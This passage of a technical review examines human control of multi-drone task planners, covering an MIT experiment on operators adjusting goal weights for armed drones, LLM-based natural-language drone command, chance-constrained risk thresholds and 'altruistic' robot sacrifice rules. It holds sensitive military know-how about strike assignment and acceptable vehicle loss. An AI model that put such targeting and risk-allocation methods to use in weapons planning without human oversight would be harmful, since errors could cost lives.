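| 0–5 | Cover as much area as possible to find new targets. Tracking is a low priority. Destroy no hostiles. |
| 5–10 | Search the two southern quadrants, then track known targets. Destroy no hostiles. |
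| 10–15 | Track all targets closely. Second priority: save fuel. Third priority: destroy hostiles. |
| 15–20 | Destroy all hostiles. |

As in Golden Horde, these rules of engagement combined priorities with limits on the use of force. Neither adjustable interface could fully represent the orders for minutes 10 to 15. With the combination interface, operators could select all three goals as equals or leave some out. With the one-priority interface, they had to choose one goal at a time and keep switching.

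The command centre sent its orders in words, and the operator turned them into settings. Adjustable weights therefore moved part of the decision from the engineer to the operator, who was closer to the commander but still had to interpret the orders. If the operator misread an order or selected the wrong goal, the planner would optimise for the wrong priority.

### Better awareness, but no clear gain in performance

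The researchers measured overall performance by the area covered, the targets found, the time spent tracking them and the number of hostile targets destroyed. They found no significant difference between the three interfaces on any of these measures. Other results did differ:

| Average result (standard mission / changing mission) | Fixed weights | One priority | Any combination |
|---|---|---|---|
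| Targets found | 72% / 90% | 87% / 91% | 84% / 89% |
| Correct answers to questions about the mission | 80% / 70% | 75% / 85% | 95% / 95% |
| Unknown targets correctly reclassified | 40% / 47% | 63% / 77% | 65% / 90% |
| Operators' rating of their own performance, out of 5 | 2.8 / 3.0 | 3.1 / 3.2 | 3.9 / 3.7 |

People with the combination interface had better situational awareness of the mission. They answered more of the command centre's questions correctly and were better than the fixed-weight group at reclassifying unknown targets when new intelligence arrived. They also answered some questions more quickly, which suggests they had attention to spare. Clare and colleagues think choosing goals kept them more involved in the mission.

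They rated their performance and confidence higher than the other groups did, although they did not perform significantly better. They were no more satisfied with the planner's plans. An operator's confidence is therefore weak evidence for a commander that an interface works.

With ten people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from adjustable weights. In the standard mission, the two groups with adjustable weights found 12 to 15 percentage points more targets than the fixed-weight group, but the overall difference among the three groups was not statistically significant. In the changing mission, where adjustable weights should have helped most, all three groups found about 90% of the targets.

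One reason may be that operators in the fixed-weight group could still correct some of the planner's choices by ranking targets, creating search tasks and refusing strikes. No group had to accept whatever the planner proposed, so the experiment compared different amounts of control.

The four performance measures also left out fuel saving, which the command centre had made the second priority for five minutes. An operator who followed that order might have gained nothing by it, or even lost time. This is a smaller version of the problem with testing DMR only by the formula it was designed to minimise.

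Clear orders may have mattered more than the interface. Operators found 11% more targets when their orders changed every five minutes than when they stayed the same. The changing orders were more specific about what to do next and reminded them of their goals. But the targets were in different places in the two missions, so one mission may have been easier.

### Three forbidden strikes

The one-priority interface worked well for pursuing a single goal. In the first five minutes of the changing mission, when the order was to search for new targets, its users found an average of 7.0 of the ten, compared with 5.8 for the fixed-weight group and 5.9 for the combination group.

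It was also the only interface whose users broke the rules. Three of them destroyed a hostile target during the first ten minutes, when the orders forbade it. The planner assigned strikes only if destroying hostiles was the selected goal, so each of these operators presumably got past both safeguards, overriding the zero weight by selecting that goal and then giving the final human approval for the launch.

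Clare suggests that these operators may have concentrated too much on a single goal, or that the number of changes they had to make increased the chance of a mistake. They changed the weights an average of 28.3 times in a 20-minute mission, about once every 42 seconds, compared with 12.4 times for the combination group. Someone who keeps switching goals to compare the resulting plans could easily accept a plan that the orders rule out. The study could not establish whether the cause was the interface, the training or inexperience.

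Chance could also explain the result. If the interface had no effect and three of the 30 people made this mistake at random, all three would be in the same group about 9% of the time. The result is a good reason to distrust the one-priority interface for armed drones, but it is far from proof that the interface caused the violations.

The fixed-weight group had the opposite problem. Its planner kept proposing strikes that the orders forbade, and the operators could not switch off any goal. All ten refused at least one strike during the changing mission, and nine refused two or more. Operators using the other two interfaces refused only one strike across all missions. Nobody in the fixed-weight group approved a forbidden strike, so the final check worked in their case.

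But the button for refusing a strike also changed the target's label from hostile to unknown, so operators had to make the map less accurate to obey the order. They could restore the label once strikes were allowed, but many didn't, which Clare attributes to poor system design and training. He therefore excluded this group when comparing the number of targets destroyed in the changing mission.

Some caution about the benefits is also warranted because Clare counted about 36 tests and noted that roughly two would probably appear significant by chance. After a strict correction for this, the combination group's self-ratings of performance and confidence are still significantly higher than the fixed-weight group's, and the difference in the number of weight changes also remains significant. The gains in situational awareness and the one-priority group's fast start are no longer significant.

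### "I had to trick it"

Some participants felt they were working against the planner even with the combination interface. One of its users complained that a lot was hidden and wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things." A participant with the one-priority interface could not understand why the planner left tasks unassigned while some vehicles seemed idle. Just over half of all participants wanted to assign vehicles to certain tasks themselves.

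Some of these complaints may have been unjustified. A vehicle that looked idle might have been about to refuel, or too slow to reach the task in time. Clare recommended that the software explain why it could not assign a task. That would help an operator tell whether the task was impossible or just had a low score, which the weights alone can't show.

An operator who has to trick a planner is also trying to express something the settings don't cover. Five goals with two positions each give 32 combinations, but none means "follow this target unless the other one moves towards the town". Operators can sometimes get the result they want by creating a false search task or changing a label. Anyone who later reads the settings will then misunderstand what the operator was trying to do.

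An earlier experiment by Forest and three colleagues, published in 2007, had found this mismatch. Six participants planned a mission for several drones against targets with known values and risks. The planner scored plans on target value, risk, the share of missiles used, distance and time. Some interfaces had sliders that let participants change the weights of these five factors. The instructions encouraged participants to maximise target value and minimise mission time.

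According to Clare, the best plans by those two measures came from an interface that did not let people change the weights. In discussions afterwards, participants said they had set their own risk tolerances and considered factors besides value and time. The planner had a weight for risk but no information about how much risk each person would accept. Participants still gave their highest rating to the interface that offered the most control.

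People scored lower on value and time partly because they cared about other things, so the lower scores do not mean that they made the plans worse. An officer might well prefer a slightly slower plan that is less likely to lose a drone. But the instructions named the two priorities, and a commander who gave such orders might not want operators to add their own view of risk.

In a related thesis, *Trust-based design of human-guided algorithms*, Thomer (2007) concluded that operators needed more information about the algorithm and its solutions to judge how far to trust them. The MIT participants' later complaints suggest that adjustable weights did not meet that need.

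Neither study shows how officers would behave in combat. Six people are too few to establish much, and the 30 in the MIT experiment were mainly students who knew that no one would die. An earlier test with OPS-USERS had found no difference between people with and without military experience, which is mildly reassuring. The MIT simulation also assumed sensors that never missed a target within range or reported a false one, whereas real operators often have to decide whether to believe a report before deciding how much it matters.

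### Giving orders in plain language

More recent work often replaces the checkboxes with ordinary language. In *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested such a system with ten drone operators, from novices to experts. The operators worked in a simulated disaster area, where they could speak or mark an image, and a language model turned their request into a plan for three drones. Each person tried four methods in ten scenarios, for 400 trials in total. Compared with traditional command-based interfaces, the language model cut completion time by about 64% and self-reported workload by about 43%, and improved the success rate by 7%.

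These gains are much larger than any in the MIT study, but the newer experiment used a traditional interface as its baseline, which required the operator to turn a goal into coordinates, routes and sensor settings by hand. Even the fixed-weight group at MIT had a planner that did most of this work. The newer experiment shows that automating the translation saves a lot of effort, but not whether people get better results when they can change a planner's priorities. Its drones also had different roles, such as mapping the area, searching for survivors and relaying signals, so there was less to decide about which drone should do each task.

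The language model converts each request into a structured record that includes a priority, which the system uses when tasks compete for resources. If the operator doesn't mention a priority, the model presumably has to infer one. Its guess, which could change with the wording of the request, then replaces a weight fixed by an engineer. The operator can at least inspect the result, because the system displays a summary of the plan and makes the model's stated reasoning and the code available.

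No drone moves until the operator confirms the plan. Ji and colleagues seem too optimistic when they argue that this completely removes the risk of the model's errors affecting the mission. Three people at MIT approved launches that their orders plainly forbade, and a wrong priority in a plan is harder to notice than a request to fire.

In *Human-Friendly Control of Drones and Drone Swarms Using Natural Language* (2026), De Cubber and Doroftei of Belgium's Royal Military Academy propose a more restricted system. An operator might say "send two drones to patrol the perimeter", but the software can start only the types of task on a predefined list. It divides the work by simple rules, such as splitting a search area into parts, and can show how it has interpreted a command before acting on it. The researchers warn that a more expressive interface may be less predictable and harder to use.

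The MIT results suggest the opposite about ease of use. The combination interface was more expressive than the one-priority interface, but its users made fewer than half as many changes and broke no rules. An interface that is too simple can create work because the operator has to keep switching between priorities that should be combined. De Cubber and Doroftei's paper is conceptual and had no participants, so it doesn't show how far this applies to language.

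*UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026), which turns one instruction into a mission for several drones, ran 255 simulated missions without human participants, so it presents its implications for operators as hypotheses. In *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025), people used a tablet to mark hazards that a group of robots did not know about. They corrected the group's information rather than its priorities, as the MIT operators also did when they reclassified targets.

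None of these studies compares the same planner with and without operator control of its goals, so the MIT experiment is still the most direct evidence of the group, despite its age and small size.

The experiment's finding that adjustable weights added no measurable workload may not hold for larger groups. *FleetScape* (2026) tested pilots who supervised 5, 10 or 15 drones through a mixed-reality display. Pilots were less aware of the drones' status with 10 or 15 drones than with five, and each drone completed less inspection work, especially in fleets of 15. Operators may have time to reconsider the goals every minute or two with four vehicles but leave them unchanged with 15.

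Operators could also set limits before the software starts planning. In *Centralized Control Architecture for Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms*, Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich (2026) call this "anticipatory" oversight. They argue that it can work in decentralised groups, where continuous supervision is difficult, although they prefer central control when failure would have very serious consequences. In OPS-USERS, the vehicles bid among themselves while the operator supervised them through a ground station. If they lost the link to the station, they could carry on with a plan, but the operator could no longer send them new priorities.

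## Risk thresholds in chance-constrained allocation, 2009 to 2013

An operator who may lose contact with a group can at least decide beforehand how much risk to allow in its plan. In *chance-constrained* planning, the operator does this by setting a *risk threshold*, the maximum allowed probability that the plan will do worse than the planner predicted. Two groups at MIT adapted the idea to teams of vehicles between 2009 and 2013. One, which included Jonathan How, built it into CBBA. The other modeled risk as a good that vehicles buy from a fixed supply.

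### Three ways to compare uncertain plans

If a planner has only a rough estimate of a drone's speed, it can't calculate a plan's exact score, only how likely each score is. *Distributed Chance-Constrained Task Allocation for Autonomous Multi-Agent Teams* (Ponda, Johnson and How, 2012) describes three ways to choose between plans in this situation. The planner can maximise the average score, the worst possible score, or the score that the plan will reach with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is the risk threshold.

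Suppose a fast plan scores 100 with a probability of 92% and 30 otherwise, while a steady plan always scores 70.

| What the planner compares | Fast plan | Steady plan | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 94.4 | 70 | Fast |
| Worst score | 30 | 70 | Steady |
| Score reached with 95% probability (ε = 5%) | 30 | 70 | Steady |
| Score reached with 90% probability (ε = 10%) | 100 | 70 | Fast |

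The choice changes when the threshold reaches 8%. A commander who asked only for "low risk" could have meant a threshold above or below that.

A third plan scores 85 with a probability of 96% and 10 otherwise. It beats the other two at a threshold of 5%, so each of the three methods leads to a different plan. Its worst score is also the lowest of the three. A threshold can still allow this because it limits how often a plan may fall short, but not by how much.

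Maximising the average score also differs from planning with average inputs. If a drone takes ten minutes on average to reach a task that expires after eleven, a planner that uses the average flight time will count the task's full value, even though the drone will sometimes arrive too late and score nothing. Ponda and colleagues warn that planning this way can produce a badly wrong estimate of even a plan's average performance.

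### Bidding with a margin for bad luck

The third method is hard to use without a central planner, because the threshold applies to the group's total score and no drone can calculate that alone. Ponda and colleagues therefore give each drone its own threshold, εᵢ, and have it bid as follows:

1. The drone draws many random samples of the things it is unsure of, such as its speed and how long each task will take.
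2. For each sample, it calculates how much a new task would add to its score.
3. It sorts the results and bids the one that has a share εᵢ of the results at or below it. With 1,000 samples and a threshold of 5%, that is the 50th lowest.
4. It adds the task with the highest bid to its bundle and repeats the process. The drones then exchange bids, and CBBA settles the winners as usual.

If two drones would add the same amount on average, the more predictable one will usually bid more and win the task.

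The bid also depends on the number of samples. With 100 samples and a threshold of 1%, the bid is the lowest result, which could vary a lot between sets of samples. Ponda's thesis on the same work, *Robust Distributed Planning Strategies for Autonomous Multi-Agent Teams* (2012), lets each drone choose its number of samples to suit its computing power. Sampled scores can also break CBBA's rule of diminishing gains, so the thesis uses bid warping.

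### From the mission's threshold to each drone's

Giving every drone the mission's own threshold would be far too cautious, because the drones are unlikely all to have bad luck at once. To find a better value, Ponda and colleagues assume that the drones' scores vary independently, that each follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution, and that all drones have the same threshold. The result, in slightly different notation from theirs, is:

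εᵢ = Φ(H × Φ⁻¹(ε)), where H = √(σ₁² + … + σₙ²) / (σ₁ + … + σₙ)

Here ε is the mission's threshold and σᵢ is the standard deviation of drone i's score. Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity falls below a point z standard deviations above its mean, and Φ⁻¹ gives the z that corresponds to a given probability.

For nine identical drones, H is 1/3. At a mission threshold of 5%, Φ⁻¹(ε) is −1.645, and a third of that is −0.548. The probability of falling below −0.548 is about 29%, so that is each drone's threshold. For four identical drones, H is 1/2 and each drone's threshold is about 21%.

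Nine drones with a 29% risk each can give a mission a 5% risk. Suppose each drone scores 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 20. At a risk threshold of 29%, each drone's predicted score is 89, and the nine predictions total 801. The group's actual total averages 900, with a standard deviation of only 60 because some drones' good luck offsets others' bad luck. The total therefore has about a 5% chance of falling below 801.

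If each drone used a threshold of 5% instead, its predicted score would be only 67, for a group total of 604. The group would score lower than that about once in 2.5 million missions. This is far more caution than the commander had asked for, and it would lead the group to turn down valuable but uncertain tasks.

The formula could also mislead an investigator, who might find a 29% threshold in one drone's log and think an operator had been reckless, even though the commander had approved only 5% for the mission.

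### When pooling fails

Pooling works only if the drones' luck is largely independent and the planner knows how much their scores vary. In the nine-drone example, the group would still predict a total of 801 if either assumption were wrong, but the real chance of falling short would be higher:

| What is actually true | Chance of a total below 801 |
|---|---|
| Independent scores, standard deviation 20, as assumed | 5% |
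| Correlation of 0.1 between every two drones | 11% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 23% |
| Perfect correlation | 29% |
| Independent scores, but a standard deviation of 40 | 21% |

Even a weak correlation more than doubles the risk. A headwind slows every drone flying into it, and a jammer that blocks one drone's satellite navigation probably blocks its neighbours' as well. Ponda's thesis gives wind, magnetic variations and poor visibility as examples of conditions that affect all agents at once. It says that performance may suffer if the planner ignores them, but that sharing samples would take too much communication. The problem is worse in war because an enemy will try to make the drones fail together.

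A wrong standard deviation is hard to spot in the settings because, for identical drones, H depends only on the number of drones. The threshold stays at 29% however much their scores vary. The error affects only the predicted score, which will be too high if the engineer has underestimated the variation.

### Tests with one drone and with six

Ponda and colleagues simulated a mission with one drone and ten tasks, and another with six drones and 60 tasks. The faster drones were less predictable than the slower ones, and the tasks with higher rewards carried much more uncertainty. A task lost value if a drone finished it late, and was worth nothing once its time window had closed.

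Each planner was judged by the score it could guarantee at a given level of risk. The chance-constrained planner did better than ordinary CBBA at every level. It matched the worst-case planner at a threshold of zero and beat it as the threshold rose. Ordinary CBBA put too many tasks in each route because it used average durations and speeds. The chance-constrained planner would leave out a task that was likely enough to delay a valuable one, so the threshold also affects which tasks go undone.

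With six drones, the method did as well as a central greedy planner that used the same threshold. When the researchers gave each drone the mission's threshold without adjusting it, the group took much less risk than allowed and scored lower.

The researchers set H to √(2/6) for this test to represent a mixed team. The formula gives this value if three of the six drones account for all the variation. At a mission threshold of 5%, each drone's threshold is then about 17%, compared with 25% if the six were identical. Ponda's thesis suggests that drones could simply pick a value of H that roughly reflects how mixed the team is. A commander who set the mission's threshold at 5% would probably never see the chosen value of H, although it affects how cautiously every drone plans.

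The results show that the method makes good use of an accurate model of the uncertainty, but the paper describes no test in which the planner's model was wrong.

### Sharing risk in a mixed team

Ponda, Johnson and How (2013), in *Risk allocation strategies for distributed chance-constrained task allocation*, proposed several ways to divide risk among similar and dissimilar drones. Ponda's thesis describes such strategies in detail.

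The thesis compares Gaussian, exponential and gamma distributions for the scores of similar drones. A drone that arrives on time gets the maximum reward, so scores tend to cluster near the maximum, with a tail of low ones. An exponential or gamma distribution, reversed so that its tail is on the low side, fits this pattern better than the symmetrical Gaussian. With nine drones and a mission threshold of 5%, the exponential formula gives each drone a threshold of about 21%, compared with 29% for the Gaussian.

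In simulations with six similar drones, all three assumptions gave better results than using the mission's threshold for every drone. The exponential version did best at higher thresholds and the Gaussian at lower ones, but the differences were small.

A mixed team can keep equal thresholds and account for the differences between drones through H, or it can let each type of drone fall the same number of points below its average. Suppose three drones have a standard deviation of 30 and three have one of 10. At a mission threshold of 5%, the first option gives every drone a threshold of 23%. The second lets each drone fall 15 points short, which gives thresholds of 31% for the more variable drones and 7% for the others. A third option, making each type's share of the shortfall proportional to its standard deviation, gives equal thresholds again.

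Equal thresholds did clearly better in the simulations. With unequal thresholds, the unpredictable drones planned too boldly and the steady ones too cautiously, although the overall risk was about equally close to the target in both cases. Ponda chose between the options by their mission scores. A commander might have other reasons to let one part of a force take more risk than another, for example because it is the main effort.

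### A market for risk

Ono and Williams (2009), in *Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems using Tâtonnement*, studied missions that fail if even one vehicle does. The operator sets a limit on the probability of mission failure. By Boole's inequality, this probability is no greater than the sum of the vehicles' individual failure probabilities, so the software can divide the limit among the vehicles.

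Dividing a 5% risk limit equally among nine drones allows each a risk of about 0.56%, compared with 29% under the Gaussian formula. One drone's high score can offset another's low score, but not a crash if any crash counts as failure.

Boole's inequality holds whether or not the failures are connected, so a shared headwind does not invalidate dividing the risk limit among the vehicles. Each vehicle's probability of failure still has to be right. If vehicles tend to fail together, the real risk will be below the limit and the plan may be more cautious than necessary. Engineers still use the inequality this way. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) describes a method that chooses the shares of risk while the system is running.

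Equal shares are often wasteful, because some vehicles gain much more than others from taking a risk. Ono and Williams find better ones through a simulated market:

1. The software announces a price for risk.
2. Each vehicle calculates how much risk to buy. It minimises the cost of its own plan plus the price of the risk that the plan takes.
3. If the vehicles want more risk than the limit allows, the price goes up. If they want less, it goes down.
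4. The process repeats until demand matches supply.

They prove that, under their assumptions, this gives the lowest total cost for the team. The vehicles have no budgets, so the price only helps to divide the risk, with more risk going to the vehicles that benefit most from it.

In their main example, a water tanker and a reconnaissance drone fly over a forest fire with a combined risk limit of 0.1%. Both work better at low altitude, but the researchers penalized altitude 100 times as heavily for the tanker. The market allocated 99.2% of the risk to the tanker and 0.8% to the reconnaissance drone, which correspond to failure probabilities of about 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 125,000.

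The 100-to-1 ratio therefore exposed one vehicle to nearly all the danger. This may not matter much if nobody is on board, but Ono and Williams say their approach is particularly useful for risks such as loss of life, and they also discuss crewed systems. With two crews, the same calculation could put almost all the danger on one of them. A commander might do that too, but would know about it and could send the other crew next time.

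The market is also faster than central planning, averaging 38 seconds with eight vehicles against 319 for the central method. But every round has to wait for the slowest vehicle. A shorter paper, Ono and Williams (2009), *Market-based Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems*, adds that the method assumes no constraints linking one vehicle to another, so it does not cover collisions between them.

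### What counts as risk

A commander who accepts risk may be thinking of danger to civilians or friendly troops, or of escalation. For Ponda and colleagues, risk means a low mission score. For Ono and Williams it means breaking a constraint, such as a minimum height. In *Planning for Mission Efficiency, Robustness, and Resilience for Unmanned Autonomous Systems* (2026), it is the probability of losing an aircraft in each square of a map. (Some planners accept such losses deliberately.)

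Like DMR's objective, none of these measures includes harm to civilians unless an engineer adds it. Ponda and colleagues also leave out uncertain constraints, which they say are much harder to handle. A 5% threshold in their method therefore could not limit the probability that drones would strike a protected site they had misidentified.

*A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) gives a search-and-rescue example in which failing to find the target is a "minor" hazard, to be kept below one in a thousand per hour. A collision involving several drones is "catastrophic", and its limit is a million times stricter. A safety engineer may therefore rank these events very differently from a score based only on completed searches, which would measure failed searches but count a collision only through the searches that the lost drones did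 not finish.

There is still a good case for a stated threshold. One commander may call a risk "moderate" that another considers reckless, while 5% means the same to everybody who knows what the planner is measuring. People can also check the threshold against results. If a group falls below its predicted scores in 30 missions out of 100 at a 5% threshold, something is wrong with the model. A commander's intuition is much harder to test this way, and the commander may not be able to explain it.

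An officer told that a mission carries "5% risk" may assume, because the number is precise, that it covers everything that could go wrong. It covers only the risks the engineers modelled. A commander relying on intuition is less precise but can consider a rumour about refugees on the road, which the planning algorithm can't use unless somebody turns it into a number.

The risk threshold doesn't specify what counts as failure. The planner looks for the highest score it can predict at that level of risk, so a 5% risk might mean a 5% chance of finding fewer than eight targets out of ten, or fewer than two. A commander needs to see the predicted score as well as the threshold. Ono and Williams mention an alternative that may suit commanders better, which is to set a minimum level of performance and minimise the risk of falling short of it.

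### Work in 2025 and 2026

*Risk-Bounded Multi-Agent Visual Navigation via Iterative Risk Allocation* (Parimi and Williams, 2025) revived the risk market and applied it to groups of robots that plan routes from camera images. The user sets one risk budget for the whole group, and the software redistributes it when a robot cannot find a route within its share. Singapore's Defence Science and Technology Agency supported the research, which included a demonstration with small drones.

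In Parimi and Williams's tests, fixed equal shares of the risk budget never succeeded, whereas redistributing it usually worked unless the budget was extremely tight. This is consistent with Ponda's result that equal thresholds work best, because Ponda's drones could leave a risky task to another drone. Each of Parimi and Williams's robots had its own destination, and some had to pass through dangerous areas to get there.

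Their budget limits the total of a learned penalty for going near obstacles, not a probability. In the tests, a budget of 0% allowed only as much risk as the safest plan and 100% allowed as much as the shortest one, so "25%" did not mean a 25% chance of a crash. They suggest that a user who finds the plan too aggressive for one robot can reduce the budget, but this may make the other robots more cautious too.

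*Adaptive Bi-Level Multi-Robot Task Allocation and Learning under Uncertainty* (2025) sets a required probability of success for each task instead of one for the whole mission. A commander could use this to require near certainty for one task and accept a high risk of failure for another, which a single threshold for the total score doesn't allow.

Tests of whether systems stay within their thresholds have also become easier to find. In *Chance-Constrained Inspection Viewpoint Sequencing for On-Orbit Servicing via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a learned planner for inspecting spacecraft entered a forbidden zone no more often than its setting allowed at any level tested. The method in *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* (2026) kept a robot's average rate of contact below limits ranging from 30% to 2%, but individual runs could exceed them, which matters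 to a commander who will carry out the mission only once.

How's group has since returned to maximising the average for at least one problem. Rossano, Lim and How (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Robot Task Allocation With Strongly Coupled Inter-Robot Rewards*, point out that Ponda's method can't prepare for the possibility that one robot will need another's help. Their auction gives a debris-clearing robot useful work near searches that may need it. In simulated disaster relief, this raised the expected value of the mission by up to 15% compared with assigning spare robots to the searches. They still draw the uncertain outcomes independently, so their method would underestimate the chance of a storm blocking every search area at once.

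*Reinforcement Learning Based Heterogeneous Task Allocation Under Spatio-Temporal Environmental Uncertainty* (2026) comes closer to that situation by modelling environmental conditions that affect robots' speed, communication and observations. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Task Assignment Under Distribution Shifts*, Garces, Castro and colleagues (2026) address the problem of a wrong model with a planner that predicts future requests but gives the predictions less weight when recent ones have been inaccurate. The planner can also reassign tasks that robots haven't started. They tested it on real nursing requests from a hospital, where it reduced waiting times and completed nearly all the tasks. A hospital's steady stream of requests provides evidence for checking predictions, but a group of munitions may be used up before there is enough evidence that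 its model is wrong.

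## Robots that accept loss for the team, 2020 to 2026

Some planners assign each vehicle a value and accept its loss if the mission gains enough in return, rather than using a risk threshold to limit how often a plan may go wrong. Any score function that includes both mission value and vehicle loss sets an exchange rate between them, whether or not its designer thought of it that way.

Suppose that searching a sector is worth 8 points and that the enemy has a 60% chance of shooting down the drone that searches it. If the penalty for losing a drone is 5 points, the expected penalty is 3, the search has a net value of 5, and the software sends the drone. If the penalty is 15 points, the expected penalty is 9, the net value is −1, and the drone stays at base. The software stops sending the drone when the penalty exceeds about 13.3 points.

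This assumes that the drone transmits what it sees along the way. If the search counts only when the drone returns, it is worth 3.2 points on average, and the decision changes when the penalty for losing the drone is about 5.3 points. How much risk a robot takes also depends on how information is measured. *When Information is Worth the Risk* (2026) compares several information measures for exploring robots. A standard measure with no penalty for risk greatly reduced uncertainty but exposed the robots to a lot of danger, while some of the others led to more cautious exploration.

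Leaving vehicle loss out of the formula gives it zero weight. Tsatsanifos, Clark and colleagues (2021) did this in *Modeling and Control of Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements*. In their simulation, 25 defenders protected a "high-value unit" from 100 attackers, and only the unit's survival counted. The optimised plan also saved more defenders than leaving them in place did, presumably because a destroyed defender can't protect anything. But the formula gave no weight to saving a defender that the unit would not need before the simulation ended.

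A planner can also treat reward and robot survival as separate goals. *Bi-objective trail-planning for a robot team orienteering in a hazardous environment* (Simon, Richley and colleagues, 2024) describes three robots that photograph the rooms of an art museum while guards try to stop them. Each trip on the staircase carries a 20% chance of losing the robot. The software, developed partly at a US Navy laboratory, found 167 plans with different trade-offs between expected reward and the expected number of surviving robots. At one extreme, a single robot visits the most valuable rooms on one side of the ground floor and stays off the staircase. At the other, all three robots follow overlapping routes, so that one can cover rooms that another never reaches.

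A person then picks a plan, and the choice implies an exchange rate between robots and points. Someone who accepts 0.4 more lost robots for 2 more points treats a robot as worth at most 5 points. But the person doesn't have to set this rate beforehand, as with Norkin's list of results for different weapon budgets. 167 plans are too many to read in a hurry, and whoever shortens the list makes part of the decision.

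A group can give up vehicles in four ways, and a different setting controls each:

| Form of sacrifice | Chance of losing the vehicle | What the group gains | Main setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way munition | Certain | A strike | The cost of using the munition |
| Vehicle sent into danger for information | Depends on the route | A map or a picture | The vehicle's loss cost |
| Vehicle that shields others | Higher than if it looked after itself | Less danger for its teammates | How much each vehicle's risk counts |
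| Spare vehicle | The assumed failure rate | A better chance of finishing the task | The assumed failure rate |

Weapon-target assignment covers the loss of a munition when it is used. The other three forms of loss are harder to foresee, because the plan might work without losing anything.

### Algorithmic altruism

In *algorithmic altruism*, each robot considers its teammates' gains and losses as well as its own when it chooses a route. The idea comes from the biologist W. D. Hamilton, who argued in 1963 that evolution favours helping a relative when C < r × B, where C is the cost to the helper, B is the benefit to the relative, and r is how closely the two are related. For full siblings r is a half, so the benefit must be more than twice the cost. Brooks Butler and Magnus Egerstedt adapted the rule to robots in *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), replacing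 reproduction with the rate of completing tasks.

Butler, Certório and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative Risk-Aware Exploration in Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems Using Algorithmic Altruism*, apply it to mixed teams exploring dangerous places. Each robot i has a value, λᵢ, and scores its own route as:

uᵢ = information gained − α × overlap with other robots' routes − λᵢ × hazard along the route

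The hazard includes known dangers and a charge for entering places that no robot has covered yet. The robot changes to a new route if:

Cᵢ < Σⱼ γᵢⱼ Bᵢⱼ, where γᵢⱼ = λⱼ / λᵢ

Cᵢ is the number of points robot i would give up by changing, and Bᵢⱼ is the number teammate j would gain.

Suppose a robot with a value of 15 could scout an unexplored corridor. Scouting would add 0.3 to its hazard, a loss of 4.5 points, and bring it no useful information for itself. A robot with a value of 40 would gain 2 points because the corridor would be known when it came through. That gain is multiplied by 40/15 to give 5.3, which exceeds the loss, so the lower-value robot goes in. If its value were 17, the loss would be 5.1 points and the weighted gain 4.7, so it would stay out. A robot's value affects both its loss and the weight given to the other robot's gain, so a small revision to that value can change which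 robot takes the danger.

In biology, relatedness (r) is never more than 1, so a relative's benefit never counts for more than the helper's own. The robots' "relatedness" is a ratio of values that can exceed 1, so it works more like a ranking of how expendable each robot is.

The robots take turns collecting the others' planned routes, choosing their own best reply and broadcasting it. Butler and colleagues prove that any change that raises one robot's altruistic score also raises a single team total, Σᵢ λᵢuᵢ. If that total is strictly concave, with a single peak, the process leads to the best plan. Otherwise, they can guarantee only a plan that no robot could improve by changing its route alone. Hazards scattered across a map generally make the total non-concave, so the weaker guarantee is probably the one that applies in practice.

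The team total multiplies each robot's whole score by its value, so information gathered by a 40-point robot counts 2.7 times as much as the same information gathered by a 15-point robot. The same amount of hazard counts 7.1 times as much for the 40-point robot, because the value applies twice. An engineer who entered 40 and 15 as rough prices might not expect either result.

The names of the settings could mislead an operator too. Butler and colleagues describe λ as a robot's value, vulnerability or risk sensitivity, but a robot can be vulnerable without being valuable. Another setting, β, is called the robot's tolerance to unknown risk, but a higher β increases the penalty for entering unexplored places. An operator who turned up the "tolerance" would therefore make the robot more cautious.

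### What the altruistic robots did

In simulation, Butler and colleagues compared the altruistic planner with a "selfish" one, in which each robot considers only its own score. Four robots explored a small area with two known hazards. In the main illustration, two robots had a value of 40 and two had a value of 15. With the altruistic planner, the lower-value robots did more of the exploring near the hazards, and the routes overlapped less.

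The researchers then ran 50 trials for each of five combinations of values and risk settings. Both planners reduced uncertainty by about the same amount. The most consistent benefit of altruism was that the robots kept farther apart. In teams with high or mixed values, it also reduced the value-weighted risk, which is the sum of each robot's hazard multiplied by its value.

A planner can lower the value-weighted risk while raising the total danger. Suppose a 40-point robot and a 15-point robot each face a hazard of 0.2, which gives a weighted total of 11. If the planner changes these hazards to 0.1 and 0.4, the weighted total falls to 10 while the plain total rises from 0.4 to 0.5. That may well be the right choice, but only if the values are right, and the measure takes them from the planner's own settings. The 50 trials used the same map and starting positions and differed only in the initial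 guesses at the routes, so they are weak evidence of how the method would perform elsewhere.

Small wheeled robots then carried out the plans in real time in the Robotarium, a robot test arena at the University of California, Irvine. Separate safety software kept them from colliding or leaving the arena. The hazards were contour lines in a projected image, so they could not damage a robot. The paper argues that a team can often continue after losing a member, but its experiments measure exposure to hazard without testing how the survivors would cope.

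Butler and colleagues suggest that future versions could adjust the weights for a robot's health, remaining energy or usefulness to the mission. A related paper, *Collaborative Altruistic Safety in Coupled Multi-Agent Systems* (Butler, Tan and colleagues, 2026), already lets a robot's importance change during a run. It divides a preset number by the robot's remaining safety margin, so importance rises steeply as the robot gets close to danger. In a simulation of two robots with preset numbers of 1 and 1,000, the less important robot gave the other more room to manoeuvre, and both stayed safe. With weights like these, a commander who approved the ranking at launch could not assume that it still held ten minutes later.

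### Slowing down to guard others

A robot can also take on danger to shield its teammates directly. In *Learning Coordinated Maneuver in Adversarial Environments* (2024), Hu, Limbu and colleagues studied robots crossing zones that an adversary threatens. Their examples include vehicles under covering fire and rescue robots in a burning corridor. The US Army Research Office helped fund the work.

A robot in a danger zone can guard against the adversary by slowing down. Each guard multiplies the risk to every robot in that zone by:

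1 − β × (vₘₐₓ − v) / vₘₐₓ

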